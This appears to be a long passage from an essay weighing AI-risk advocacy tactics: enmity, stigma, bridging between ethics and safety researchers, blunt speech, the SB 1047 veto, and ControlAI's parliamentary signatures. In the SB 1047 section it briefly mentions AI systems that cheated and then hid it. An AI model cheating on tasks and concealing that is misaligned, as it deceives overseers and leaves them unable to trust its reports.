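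Critch's evidence that advocates promote enmity is thin. He guesses that hundreds of people do it, but he knows of it mostly from private conversations that he doesn't want to quote. His one public example is a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, warned Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" given the chance. Critch says Yudkowsky has attacked both Hegseth and Amodei in other posts, so this one has the effect of setting the two camps against each other. A commenter who reread the post disagreed and took it as a warning to political leaders in general.

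The second step relies on self-fulfilling belief. If a leader hears often enough that a rival wants to destroy him, he prepares for it, and the rival notices the preparations. Critch thinks the harm depends on the setting. In his least harmful case, Alice is asked in private whether two leaders hate each other and says she isn't sure. In a worse case, she tells a few colleagues connected to the leaders that she thinks they do. In the worst, she tells one leader in a prominent post that the other "hates you and wants to destroy you". Even someone who never lies can choose how often to say such things, and where. This is plausible, though leaders also judge each other by their conduct, and one commenter doubted that a man with the title Secretary of War had learned from Yudkowsky that destroying opponents is a way to get things done.

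Critch explains why enmity leads to fighting by imagining that Alice becomes convinced Bob wants exactly the opposite of everything she wants. She then assumes any deal that is good for Bob is bad for her, so she sees no reason to look for one. If she is wrong, they both miss deals that would have helped them.

Critch says least about how conflict leads to catastrophe. Halting AGI would require rival companies and governments to check one another's promises, and hatred could easily prevent that. But conflict could also slow AI down. One commenter wondered whether Yudkowsky wanted conflict between companies and the government so that officials would restrict the companies, but the commenter expected officials to restrict the companies' safety measures instead. Critch believes that promoting enmity raises the risk of extinction overall, but in the post he claims only that conflict could lead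 to catastrophe, and he accepts that the benefits of open discussion may outweigh that risk.

### Replies to Critch

Several people answered that enmity may already exist on one side. If company A is working against group B and B treats A as a friend, B loses by not noticing. One commenter went further, saying that B should fight back because A will have no reason to negotiate until its hostility hurts it. Another, who had raised the point about one-sided enmity, still thought that returning it has a large downside. Once both sides are hostile, A becomes harder to persuade, and B wastes effort on attacks that do nothing for its cause.

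A warning about people's enemies can also be true, and Critch accepts that giving one can help them. He objects only that Yudkowsky was doing something else. Advocates therefore have the difficult task of judging whether a listener will use a warning to protect himself or to start a fight.

The objection about truth is harder for a bridging approach to answer. A commenter pointed to the relationship between Amodei and Altman, which the commenter thought had plainly gone beyond ordinary competition. Policymakers go to summits, and researchers write governance plans, on the assumption that the heads of AI companies can work together. If they can't, people who tactfully avoid the subject let others plan on a false assumption. Anyone arranging a joint agreement between the companies would especially need to know this. Critch's scale offers a partial solution, because Alice could tell the planners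 privately, but everyone else would go on believing something false.

In *How to think about enemies*, Alfour questions the idea that having enemies prevents negotiation. He gives the example of Greenpeace and someone who wants to fight climate change with nuclear power. They have lasting, opposed interests, and each side should expect the other to work against it. Alfour calls this enmity, but says it doesn't make Greenpeace evil. He thinks people who refuse to see enmity keep losing, while those who see it and build up some power can get the other side to negotiate. In a later comment, he argues that a clearer sense of enmity would have kept the LessWrong community from awkwardly mixing support for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with unease about them.

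Alfour and Critch partly mean different things by "enemy", since Critch means someone who acts in bad faith and Alfour includes people who may be sincere. A campaigner could follow both by saying that a company's interests conflict with the public's, without claiming that its chief executive hates anyone. But one response to Alfour's essay illustrates Critch's fear. A reader complained that five minutes of searching had turned up a reason for Greenpeace's position that Alfour never mentioned, namely that a rich country could pay a poor country's dictator for the right to ruin the poor country's environment. Calling Greenpeace an enemy gave Alfour little reason to look for that argument, though it didn't prevent him from finding it.

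### Condemning the work and condemning the worker

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wants more hostility towards the AI industry. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, he describes a social, cultural, political and economic movement against AI. He rules out violence because it nearly always damages the cause it is meant to serve. He has since argued that campaigners should call the people who build AGI reckless and evil, and shun them.

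His argument is partly about credibility. People judge other people more readily than they judge abstract forces such as an arms race. If campaigners say that an industry is gambling with everyone's children but stay friendly with its staff, listeners will conclude that they don't mean it. He also thinks the gentler approach has been tried without success. Safety advocates have talked to developers for a decade, and some took jobs at the companies to steer them, but AI capabilities still pulled further ahead of safety. Laws are slow and campaigners can't cut developers' salaries, but campaigners can make working at these companies less respectable. He would welcome back anyone who leaves and speaks out.

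Many people who share his fears would also tell a developer that the work is evil, but not that the developer is. One reason is accuracy. Someone may do terrible work in one job and behave decently everywhere else, and a person who thinks a technology is safe differs from one who wants it to kill. It is also hard to take back the word "evil" once people have shunned someone over it. Condemning the person may also backfire. A commenter on Critch's post worried that developers who are called murderers may come to accept the description and feel free to do worse, while friends who might have talked them out of the job give up on them. Miller answers that these employees know the risk and take the money anyway, so they are personally responsible for the wrong.

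An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller hopes to shame, said that the tactic would not work and that comparisons with Nazis only made him less willing to talk. He is only one person and has an obvious interest in the matter, and stigma that fails with him could still deter a graduate choosing a first job. It would have to deter many graduates, though. Another commenter on Critch's post, who wanted AI development stopped by law, thought that persuading one researcher to quit gains only the difference in skill between that person and the replacement.

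Miller's argument about credibility does not require the attack on character. "You are helping to build something that will probably kill my children, and you should resign" is severe enough to show that the speaker means it. It also gives the listener something to do, which "you are evil" does not. It could even open a bridging conversation, though probably a short one, because it is about conduct rather than character.

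### Joining AI ethics and AI safety

The longest-running attempt at bridging in this field is between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and poor working conditions. Both want limits on the same companies. Yet *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that some of the most deeply felt criticism of the 2023 pause letter came from ethics researchers, who said it dwelt on speculative dangers and ignored harm that AI companies were already doing.

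*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), which Thorburn helped write, describes the grievances between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Ethics researchers resented losing money and attention to extinction risk, and some had lost their jobs for raising concerns at companies that now invest heavily in safety. Safety researchers felt that the other side mocked them and did not answer their arguments. The two sides also had an underlying factual dispute over whether uncontrollable AI is at all likely. When safety researchers went to ethics conferences and asked directly why people dismissed the possibility, some of their hosts felt interrogated. This is awkward for the bridging approach, whose standard question is "what would change your mind?" People seem to need some reason to trust the questioner before they take that question as an invitation.

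Some ethics researchers asked the safety side, as a condition of cooperation, to admit that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful, whether or not the danger is real. Advocates of a ban can admit this fairly easily, because they want to outlaw those products.

Bristow and colleagues recommend testing disputed claims by experiment where possible and bringing researchers from both camps into the same institutions. They also ask people to become "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other camp. Members of each camp may privately doubt the views stereotypically attributed to it and wrongly think they are alone. Ishual and Bagiński wanted a list of signatures for much the same reason, though their list would have revealed agreement within one camp.

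So far these efforts have not joined the two fields. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random. They also say that the link between the fields depends on a few people, since 58% of the shortest routes between them ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the way co-authorship networks form. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conferences with mixed review panels, and shared tests that would require a model to both resist misuse and treat groups fairly.

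Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the papers say about the other field. They distinguish bridging from confrontation, from disengagement, and from "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the two sides share a stage but avoid the hard questions. A language model sorted 3,536 papers into these types:

| Type | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement | 3,373 (95.4%) |
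| Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 32 |

The 95.4% figure does not measure hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper on how models handle noisy data would count as disengaged just for having no reason to mention ethics. The sorting was also rough. When they checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate at first, and it became substantial after they changed some of their own scores in light of the model's explanations.

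Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. The few papers that engaged with the other field, whether to bridge or to confront, focused on whose values AI should follow, and none worked on making models robust against attack. Those that discussed the race between developers mostly agreed that competition undermines safety, but disagreed about whether anyone could enforce cooperation between companies and states. Many supporters and opponents of a ban disagree about the same question.

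Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields to share research problems, but leave open whether the fields' communities or philosophies can be joined. *We are fighting a shared battle* makes a more political proposal. It attributes the harms both camps fear to a single cause, the concentration of power in and through AI, and calls for an alliance against it. Such an alliance could be large, but someone who fears extinction and doesn't object to big companies as such would find it harder to join.

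### An AI version of Climate Outreach

Climate Outreach is a British charity that studies how different people think about climate change. It divides the public into seven groups by their values, researches what each group cares about and whom it trusts, and shares the results free with councils, campaigners and scientists. A communications specialist with more than ten years in climate work has proposed a counterpart for AI, which would also train doctors, clergy and other trusted people to talk about the risks. The proposer found organisations doing parts of this work but none doing all of it, and expected only modest effects on opinion. Early readers asked whether public engagement was what AI safety lacked, and whether officials and professional bodies would make a better first audience.

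Like bridging, the proposal begins with listening and would stay neutral between parties. But an organisation that finds the best message for each of seven groups may end up with seven messages, whereas bridging looks for one statement that all seven would accept. Research into what each group cares about would help with drafting a common statement, but also with telling each group what it wants to hear.

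### MIRI's large coalition

MIRI bluntly calls for a ban on superintelligence, and hopes to build a large coalition by asking supporters to agree only on that. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, responds to people who wanted the campaign to oppose AI art and robotic weapons too, so that its message could simply be "against AI". MIRI declined because it wants people who disagree about drones, self-driving cars and AI in schools to work together on the ban, and it asks supporters to pursue those other causes separately. An alliance against concentrated power would do nearly the reverse, growing by connecting many harms.

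The voting example shows how a ban campaign can also be a bridging campaign. If the same 200 people are grouped by political party instead, with 80 from group A and 20 from group B in each party, the ban wins 74% in each party and the joint inquiry 66%. Cross-group ranking now puts the ban first, although nobody has changed their mind. The ban bridges the divide between the parties, but not the one between AI companies and their critics. That may satisfy a campaigner who mainly needs votes in a legislature. It won't satisfy one who expects a ban to fail without the companies' engineers, and who will object when Yudkowsky tells Hegseth what AI executives would like to do with him.

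MIRI supports its advice with the example of the Cold War. East and West saw each other as a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear war as a different kind of threat and cooperated on a hotline between Washington and Moscow and on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that enemies can make agreements, and it fits Alfour's view better than Critch's. But both governments already believed that a nuclear war would destroy them. Some heads of AI companies have said that AI could cause extinction and have endorsed a slower pace, yet many people who build or fund these systems still don't expect to die from them. Until they do, campaigners have to establish the common fear that the two governments already had.

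## Whether plain speech puts people off

Soares thinks campaigners could spread fear of an AI catastrophe much faster if they stopped hiding their own. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he wrote in June 2025, is aimed especially at people in AI policy who expect a catastrophe but talk to officials about milder problems because they fear officials would dismiss their real worry. He thinks officials can cope with that worry, and that talking about milder problems is what puts them off.

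### Embarrassment and suspicion

Soares says listeners notice and respond to a speaker's shame, so someone who mumbles about extinction makes believing in the danger seem shameful. Few senators can check a technical argument about machine goals, but they can see whether the person making it is embarrassed. He sees no need for embarrassment, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the field's most cited researchers have said the danger is real.

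If he is right, advocates who raised extinction apologetically and got a cold reception may wrongly blame the topic instead of the apology. A commenter under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on LessWrong had found that sounding ashamed when talking about AI rarely went well, and made the speaker seem like a know-all instead of a worried person. Citing eminent names is less reliable. It works on a listener who thinks only cranks worry, but opponents can cite experts too. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), an industry letter against a California AI bill, quoted research concluding that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity".

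Soares also thinks a weak proposal makes a frightening claim harder to believe. "People can often tell when you're being fishy," he writes. Someone who expected everyone to die would probably ask for more than annual reports. A politician who notices the mismatch looks for another motive, much as Sacks did when the AI companies called for a slowdown.

But politicians are used to people who ask for less than they want. One commenter thought a sensible politician would care what a bill does, whatever its supporters say it is about. A small request looks suspicious mainly when nobody explains why it is small. An advocate can be candid and still ask for very little, for example by saying, "This could kill everyone, and reporting rules are the most this legislature will pass." In Soares's own model speech to a senator, the speaker states the belief, offers to discuss it, and suggests working together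 in the meantime wherever their interests overlap. His point about suspicion therefore still allows advocates to ask for a modest law if they are open about their fear.

A PauseAI organiser had tried and abandoned a milder approach, which was to recruit people over other complaints about AI and let them come to worry about extinction later, much as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright did little better. PauseAI's protest against Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments therefore gave extinction as a main reason to care. These failures come from one group, and legislators may respond differently from artists, but they suggest that a milder message doesn't automatically win more support.

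### What the book endorsements show

Soares's main evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which he and Yudkowsky did not soften their view. He reports how different groups responded when the two asked for endorsements:

| Whom they approached | Response |
|---|---|
| National security professionals (seven, as Soares recalls) | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time |
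| People they knew of through very distant connections | Most gave a solid endorsement |
| Famous people, by cold email | Few replied |
| Media personalities | A whole tier said they don't endorse books, but many of them offered interviews |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, and some gave private praise |

The distant connections included the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Soares gives the example of a friend whose childhood friend was the son of a well-connected economist. He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of all their attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall success rate.

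This sample is heavily selected, because the two men chose whom to ask and those people chose whether to answer. Someone who hated the book was more likely to say they were too busy than to send a hostile blurb, and Soares admits that the seventh security professional may have used that excuse. Even if the seven had been chosen at random, five out of seven would be compatible with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

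Soares answers that the endorsements would be surprising even if he had picked only the best, because "You usually just can't find cherries like those." This is a good reply to anyone who thought no serious person would endorse such a book, since a few exceptions refute that. But it doesn't show that blunt speech works better than cautious speech. To show that, he would have needed to send a gentler book to similar people and compare their responses. An author also has hours to make a case, whereas a policy adviser may have ten minutes. The members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it publicly, and politicians are the audience that cautious advisers worry about most.

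Soares also tells of a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official described worries "much bigger than that", including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares has heard the objection that officials may only be repeating what they think their supporters want to hear, and he isn't free to share all the details of such dinners. ControlAI's many briefings of British politicians are better evidence of how many officials have such worries.

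### Why the veto of SB 1047 settled nothing

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill the friend had helped draft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. Soares describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, which undersells it. Gluck (2024) explains in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that it was aimed at "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature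 weakened the bill and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

The friend concluded that Soares's advice had been wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a little more watering down might have saved it. Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Both men were treating AI as an ordinary young industry, so Soares thought the message about extinction had not got through.

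The veto could not show which account was right, because it was to be expected under both. Suppose the bill had a 70% chance of failing if the friend was right that it scared moderates, and the same chance if Soares was right that nobody saw why it was needed. Someone who began by thinking the two accounts equally likely should still think so after the veto. An event can shift the odds only if it is more likely under one account than the other.

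Soares and his friend also measured success differently. The friend cared whether the bill passed. Soares recalls telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good to the public debate, though he warns that he may be remembering this in his own favor. If he remembers correctly, he could accept his friend's whole explanation of the veto and still stand by his advice.

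Opponents' letters from the time are evidence against part of Soares's argument. Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, complained that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", as Roll Call (2024) reported. Lofgren had already written to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, saying that she rarely wrote to the California Legislature about its bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). So some politicians did think the bill was about extinction, and disliked it partly for that reason. Soares could say that the risks looked hypothetical because the bill never argued that they were real. But then he would be treating both the politicians who missed the message and those who rejected it as evidence for more bluntness.

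Soares interprets two later remarks similarly. Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast about killer robots annihilating humanity, and was rather dismissive. Vance, asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends thought these were bad signs, but he thought they were good ones because both men were at least discussing the real danger. He may be right, and he admits that the evidence was hard to interpret. But if indifference, mockery and reluctance can all count as support for speaking plainly, he needs to say in advance what reaction would count against it.

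Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 fits neither account well. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. One commenter thought lobbying by AI companies and investors had probably persuaded him, and asked which opponents would have supported a stronger bill. Soares named nobody and said he had no strong view on whether a blunter bill would have passed.

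The amendments might have shown which of the two accounts was more accurate. If wavering legislators began to support the bill as each provision was removed, that would favour the friend's account. If they got the changes they wanted and still saw no need for a law, Soares's account would look better. Researchers could get clearer evidence from an experiment in which they randomly gave legislative staff one of two summaries of the same bill, one opening with extinction and the other with cyberattacks, and compared support for the bill. The requirements would have to be identical in both. Soares wanted to change both the wording and the rules, so if a legislature had rejected his version, nobody would have known which change was responsible.

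People also disagree about how the bill affected public debate. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), issued on the day of the veto by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, credited the bill with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Soares thinks the bill's effect was between neutral and quite bad, because it implied that safety reports could deal with the problem and may have hardened politicians against regulation. The bill's backers had an obvious reason to look for good news in a defeat, but Soares has no better measurement of its effect than they do.

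The friend admitted that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" his or her idea of what people could say in Washington without being dismissed, but remained unsure whether bluntness would have worked in 2023. Another commenter attributed the change almost entirely to better AI. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive to him since the summer of 2023, and that examples of AI systems cheating and then hiding it had moved people at least as much as the systems' growing abilities. But someone who had worked on a report in 2023 remembered struggling to get the words "extinction" and even "AGI" into print, and thought caution had made sense then but not in 2025. On that view, both may have been right, the friend about the bill and Soares about the book.

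### Candid content and arrogant tone

Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what you think the real problem is. He doesn't mean being rude, and he accepts that people who seem arrogant or overconfident can provoke a backlash. Saying "You don't have to agree with me, Senator, but I think this will probably kill us" is both courageous in his sense and polite. By that standard, an adviser who argues forcefully about bioweapons while privately fearing superintelligence is being cowardly.

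Whether a statement is courageous therefore depends on who makes it. A biosecurity expert who warns about bioweapons may be naming their greatest fear. Soares objects when someone uses the same warning to avoid mentioning a larger fear, or calls a danger unlikely while believing the risk is substantial. His test is whether the speaker has "straightforwardly named the key issue", and it doesn't require frightening the listener as much as possible. A speaker who expects humanity to change course in time can give a low chance of disaster, but should still say that the present course leads to one.

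One commenter liked the advice about embarrassment but rejected the claim in the book's title. The commenter suggested that people work out what they do firmly believe, such as that the risk is real and society should do more about it, and say so without shame. This correction is useful because readers may otherwise think that only people who are nearly certain of doom can speak plainly.

### When a speaker treats a belief as obvious

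Soares originally advised people to share their concerns as if they were "obvious and sensible". A commenter who often talks about AI risk thought this was a mistake when the audience doesn't find them obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, or is an ideologue. They also find it harder to say "that isn't obvious to me, why do you think so?" The commenter had made this mistake in a talk, hoping for questions, and someone wrote a blog post criticising it. The commenter states the worry plainly but signals which parts are harder to accept. For example, it is fairly easy to believe that AI is a huge deal, but harder to believe that it might want to take our stuff.

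Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe, and said he had never wanted anyone to fake certainty. The essay now tells speakers to *remember* how straightforward and widely supported the key points are. This advice addresses the speaker's own nerves and puts less pressure on the listener.

Cautious speech can also pressure listeners. Another commenter noticed that Soares's examples of courageous statements use "I think", while his cowardly ones use phrases like "we can all agree". It is more awkward for a listener to dispute something "we can all agree" on than to disagree with one person's stated belief. A blunt first-person statement may therefore be more inviting when an advocate is trying to build bridges.

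### When a speaker really is uncertain

Soares suspects that advocates argue among themselves about whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or over 90%, and then sound unsure in front of an official, when they could all say that the race is reckless and should stop. One participant replied that the two estimates can lead to different advice, because someone at 25% thinks that many futures go well and that a badly designed halt could ruin some of them. The participant compared this to Iranian leftists who were right, in a sense, that the Shah's regime had to stop, but had not considered how much depended on what replaced it. Someone at 25% therefore has the same trouble with "stop" that Miles had with "Pause AI".

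This is a good reason to hedge about the remedy, but a weaker reason to hedge about the danger. Another participant said that many people in the field wish the race would stop but worry about stopping it badly, and end up telling outsiders only that stopping is naive, without mentioning that they wish it would happen. The person who had raised the Iranian example admitted to having sometimes done this, and now tries to mention the wish too.

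A listener usually can't tell fear from doubt, because both make a speaker sound cautious. But speakers can check which one is making them cautious by asking themselves whether they would speak differently if they knew everyone in the room agreed with them. Someone who is uncertain would sound just as uncertain in that room.

### Researchers inside the companies

In one example, Soares imagines an AI developer who says that nobody should be racing to superintelligence and that ideally every AI company would shut down, but who is building it anyway in the belief that the next person would do it worse. Soares calls the statement courageous, even though he considers the action perhaps a bit cowardly.

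In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński (2025) ask real employees to do much the same. Researchers who joined AI companies to reduce the danger, and who would prefer a ban to the present race, should say so publicly. They need not resign or ask their own company to stop while others continue. They can say that they want their company to win if one must, but would rather all of them stopped. Ishual and Bagiński argue that these researchers' silence encourages officials to think that the people closest to the work are content with it, and gives cover to colleagues who came for the salary. Researchers who stay quiet to preserve their influence may also adapt to the company until they do little with that influence.

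A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that he opposed a ban because he thought it politically unrealistic and likely to be badly carried out. He asked readers to consider honest disagreement before suspecting corruption. He also expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy people whose cooperation he needed. He was not very worried about being fired. He thought it more likely that the company would stop letting outspoken researchers talk to the media, and that senior managers would come to see safety staff as troublemakers and listen to them less. He preferred to argue inside the company, in memos and staff channels.

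Soares answered that politicians notice what company researchers leave out. He said "there is a lot of risk" sounds very different from "please shut everyone down, including me", and several elected officials had told him they never heard the second. He thought even twelve respected people in one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. He also thought that if a company silenced researchers for a passing remark of this kind, they should consider leaving and giving that as the reason. A former OpenAI researcher supported him, recalling a vague fear of speaking publicly while working there. In hindsight, that fear often had no definite basis.

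The DeepMind researcher conceded that people who hear him on a podcast and assume he is saying everything he thinks may form false beliefs. This is a real harm, because listeners can't correct for opinions they have never heard. An outsider can hardly judge whether his influence inside the company outweighs that harm.

The worry about using up political capital too soon came up here as well. One researcher who had signed the 2023 pause letter now thought it premature, and suspected that a pause would do more good later, when AI could help with safety research during the pause. Ishual replied that researchers can say a coordinated stop would be better than a race without demanding a stop this year.

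The most doubtful part of Ishual and Bagiński's proposal is that the safety community should be deeply sceptical of the motives of anyone who joins an AI company and does not speak out. Critics called this a threat and predicted that it would push people into saying more than they believe. It could also make researchers' statements less informative. A politician learns something when a company researcher calls for a ban, because researchers have reasons to keep quiet. If researchers' friends shun them for staying silent, the politician can no longer tell whether a researcher who calls for a ban believes in it or is giving in to pressure.

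Since then, some company staff have spoken more freely. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said, according to Fortune (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work and wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He was confirming Coxon's account of how seriously people there take the danger, not asking for a ban. The DeepMind researcher had said in 2025 that he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees publicly asked for every company to be shut down. Far more than 50 signed *Pacing the Frontier* the following July, but it did not ask for a shutdown. So far, the only request that company staff have publicly supported in large numbers is one that at least one of their chief executives was also willing to make.

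## Whether lawmakers need persuading or only informing

ControlAI has talked about extinction with many more politicians than Soares met over dinner, and it publishes a list of those who signed its statement. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy, argued in February 2026 that the results show cautious advocates have badly misjudged their audience. These advocates use soft words because they expect politicians to reject the real message, but Alfour thinks most politicians have never heard it.

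### Alfour's four steps

Alfour says advocates have to get people's attention, inform them, persuade them to care, and get them to act. He considers persuasion the easiest step because people already want to stay alive, and says ControlAI more or less skips it. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI meets have not heard of superintelligence or of what it would take to prevent it. The evidence Alfour shares most often is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023.

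Before the campaign began, policy experts told Alfour that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation. They said these subjects were too far outside the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme. Some advised him to stick to current problems. Alfour responds that nobody can say what politicians would reject until someone has raised it with them.

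The head of a French AI safety think tank also thinks that most people who organise AI summits or work at the UN and the OECD have never discussed the danger with anyone trying to warn them, though some have and dismissed it. But the think tank head expects a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff to change almost nothing, and thinks advocates have to keep coming back.

This disagreement is partly about what persuasion means. Alfour uses the word to mean getting people to care. One commenter objected that it normally means convincing someone that a claim is true, which is often different from informing them. An MP can care deeply about human extinction and still doubt that AI will cause it, or believe that it might and still think a ban would fail.

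### What the politicians signed

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching British politicians in late 2024. Its staff email politicians they don't know, offer a briefing, and ask them to sign the statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and act in Parliament. Alex Sobel has gone further than most. After signing, he wrote a LabourList article called *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025), drafted an amendment the following March, and introduced the bill to ban superintelligence in September.

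ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than that bill. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. They agree that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

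The statement does not use the word "ban." It cites other people's view of extinction, so signatories don't have to give their own, and a Labour MP can sign by asking a Labour government to keep its word. The signatures are therefore good evidence against the experts who said politicians would not be receptive to warnings about extinction or calls for binding regulation, but much weaker evidence that politicians will support the prohibition ControlAI wants.

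In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then immediately listed its proposals, beginning with a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. A listener could easily have taken backing for the campaign to mean that all of these parliamentarians had endorsed the ban.

### Counting the signatures

Alfour reported 112 supporters in February 2026, after more than 150 briefings. By 5 May there were 125, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Both assessors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest.

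Dividing 112 by 150 suggests that three-quarters of the people ControlAI briefed went on to sign. That is too high, because some politicians signed by email and never had a meeting. lgonza and the co-author give a rate of about 48.5% among politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign. The share looks very different when the comparison is with everyone who could have signed:

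| Who signed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 35 MPs, by a critic's count after Alfour's February essay | 650 MPs | 5% |
| 44 MPs named on ControlAI's list in May | 650 MPs | 7% |
| All 125 politicians in May | "All parliamentarians", as the assessors count them | 8.9% |
| Politicians who signed after a meeting | Those who had a meeting and were not already supporters | 48.5% |

The 8.9% figure seems too high. It implies a total of about 1,400 politicians, which is too few to include both houses at Westminster and the devolved legislatures, where 32 of the 125 signatories sit. Counting only the 93 signatories at Westminster gives a little under 7%.

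The 48.5% excludes everyone who ignored ControlAI's emails, and the politicians who accepted a meeting were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. One commenter asked how many signatures ControlAI gets for a given amount of effort, and whether ten times the staff could win over 350 MPs, a majority of the Commons. Answering those questions requires knowing how many politicians ControlAI approached.

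About half of the lawmakers it met did not sign, which is a large share if they lacked only information. Some may have fully agreed and still refused, since a minister, for example, can't easily sign a public demand on the government.

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and placed it at or near the top for speed. Their closest match was Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill and took about five and a half years to recruit 246 parliamentarians. But about half of ControlAI's signatories at Westminster are peers, who don't have to win elections. Counting only MPs makes its lead disappear:

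| Campaign | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 44 | 16 months | 33 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI did well for a small group with a strange message, but it did not recruit MPs unusually fast. It had fewer advantages than the two fastest campaigns. Only about three of its staff worked on the British Parliament, and hardly anyone there had heard of its subject. The People's Pledge started with a sympathetic press and 61% of the public in favour of a referendum. The Big Ask got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and it asked the MPs only to sign an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that commits them to very little.

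### What a signature is worth

The critic who counted 35 MPs doubted that the number was impressive. An early day motion that month had attracted 33 MPs. The critic took this as a sign that a fair number of MPs dislike AI in general and will sign things that say so. The critic then searched for what five of ControlAI's MPs had said about AI. One, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images or data centres' effect on the climate. The critic guessed that no MP counted an AI takeover among their top five issues.

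The critic objected mainly to Alfour's wider argument that a force he calls the Spectre keeps drawing money and talent into respectable projects, such as testing AI models, that let people avoid telling the public about extinction. The critic said Alfour would have to justify this by showing that ControlAI achieves more than the groups he disparages, such as those seeking more support for the UK's AI Security Institute. Lake's speech had itself relied on experiments by Apollo, which tests AI models.

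Alfour replied that he had not written an impact report. He was arguing that experts had wrongly called the subject unmentionable, and he cited the briefings and two House of Lords debates as further evidence. He also argued that people in AI policy who believe in extinction risk are being dishonest if they don't make this abundantly clear. That moral claim doesn't depend on whether anyone signed, but it can't show whether candour gets better results than quiet work, which a donor choosing between the two would want to know. The eight campaigns in the later assessment don't help answer that question, because none was run by a quieter AI safety group.

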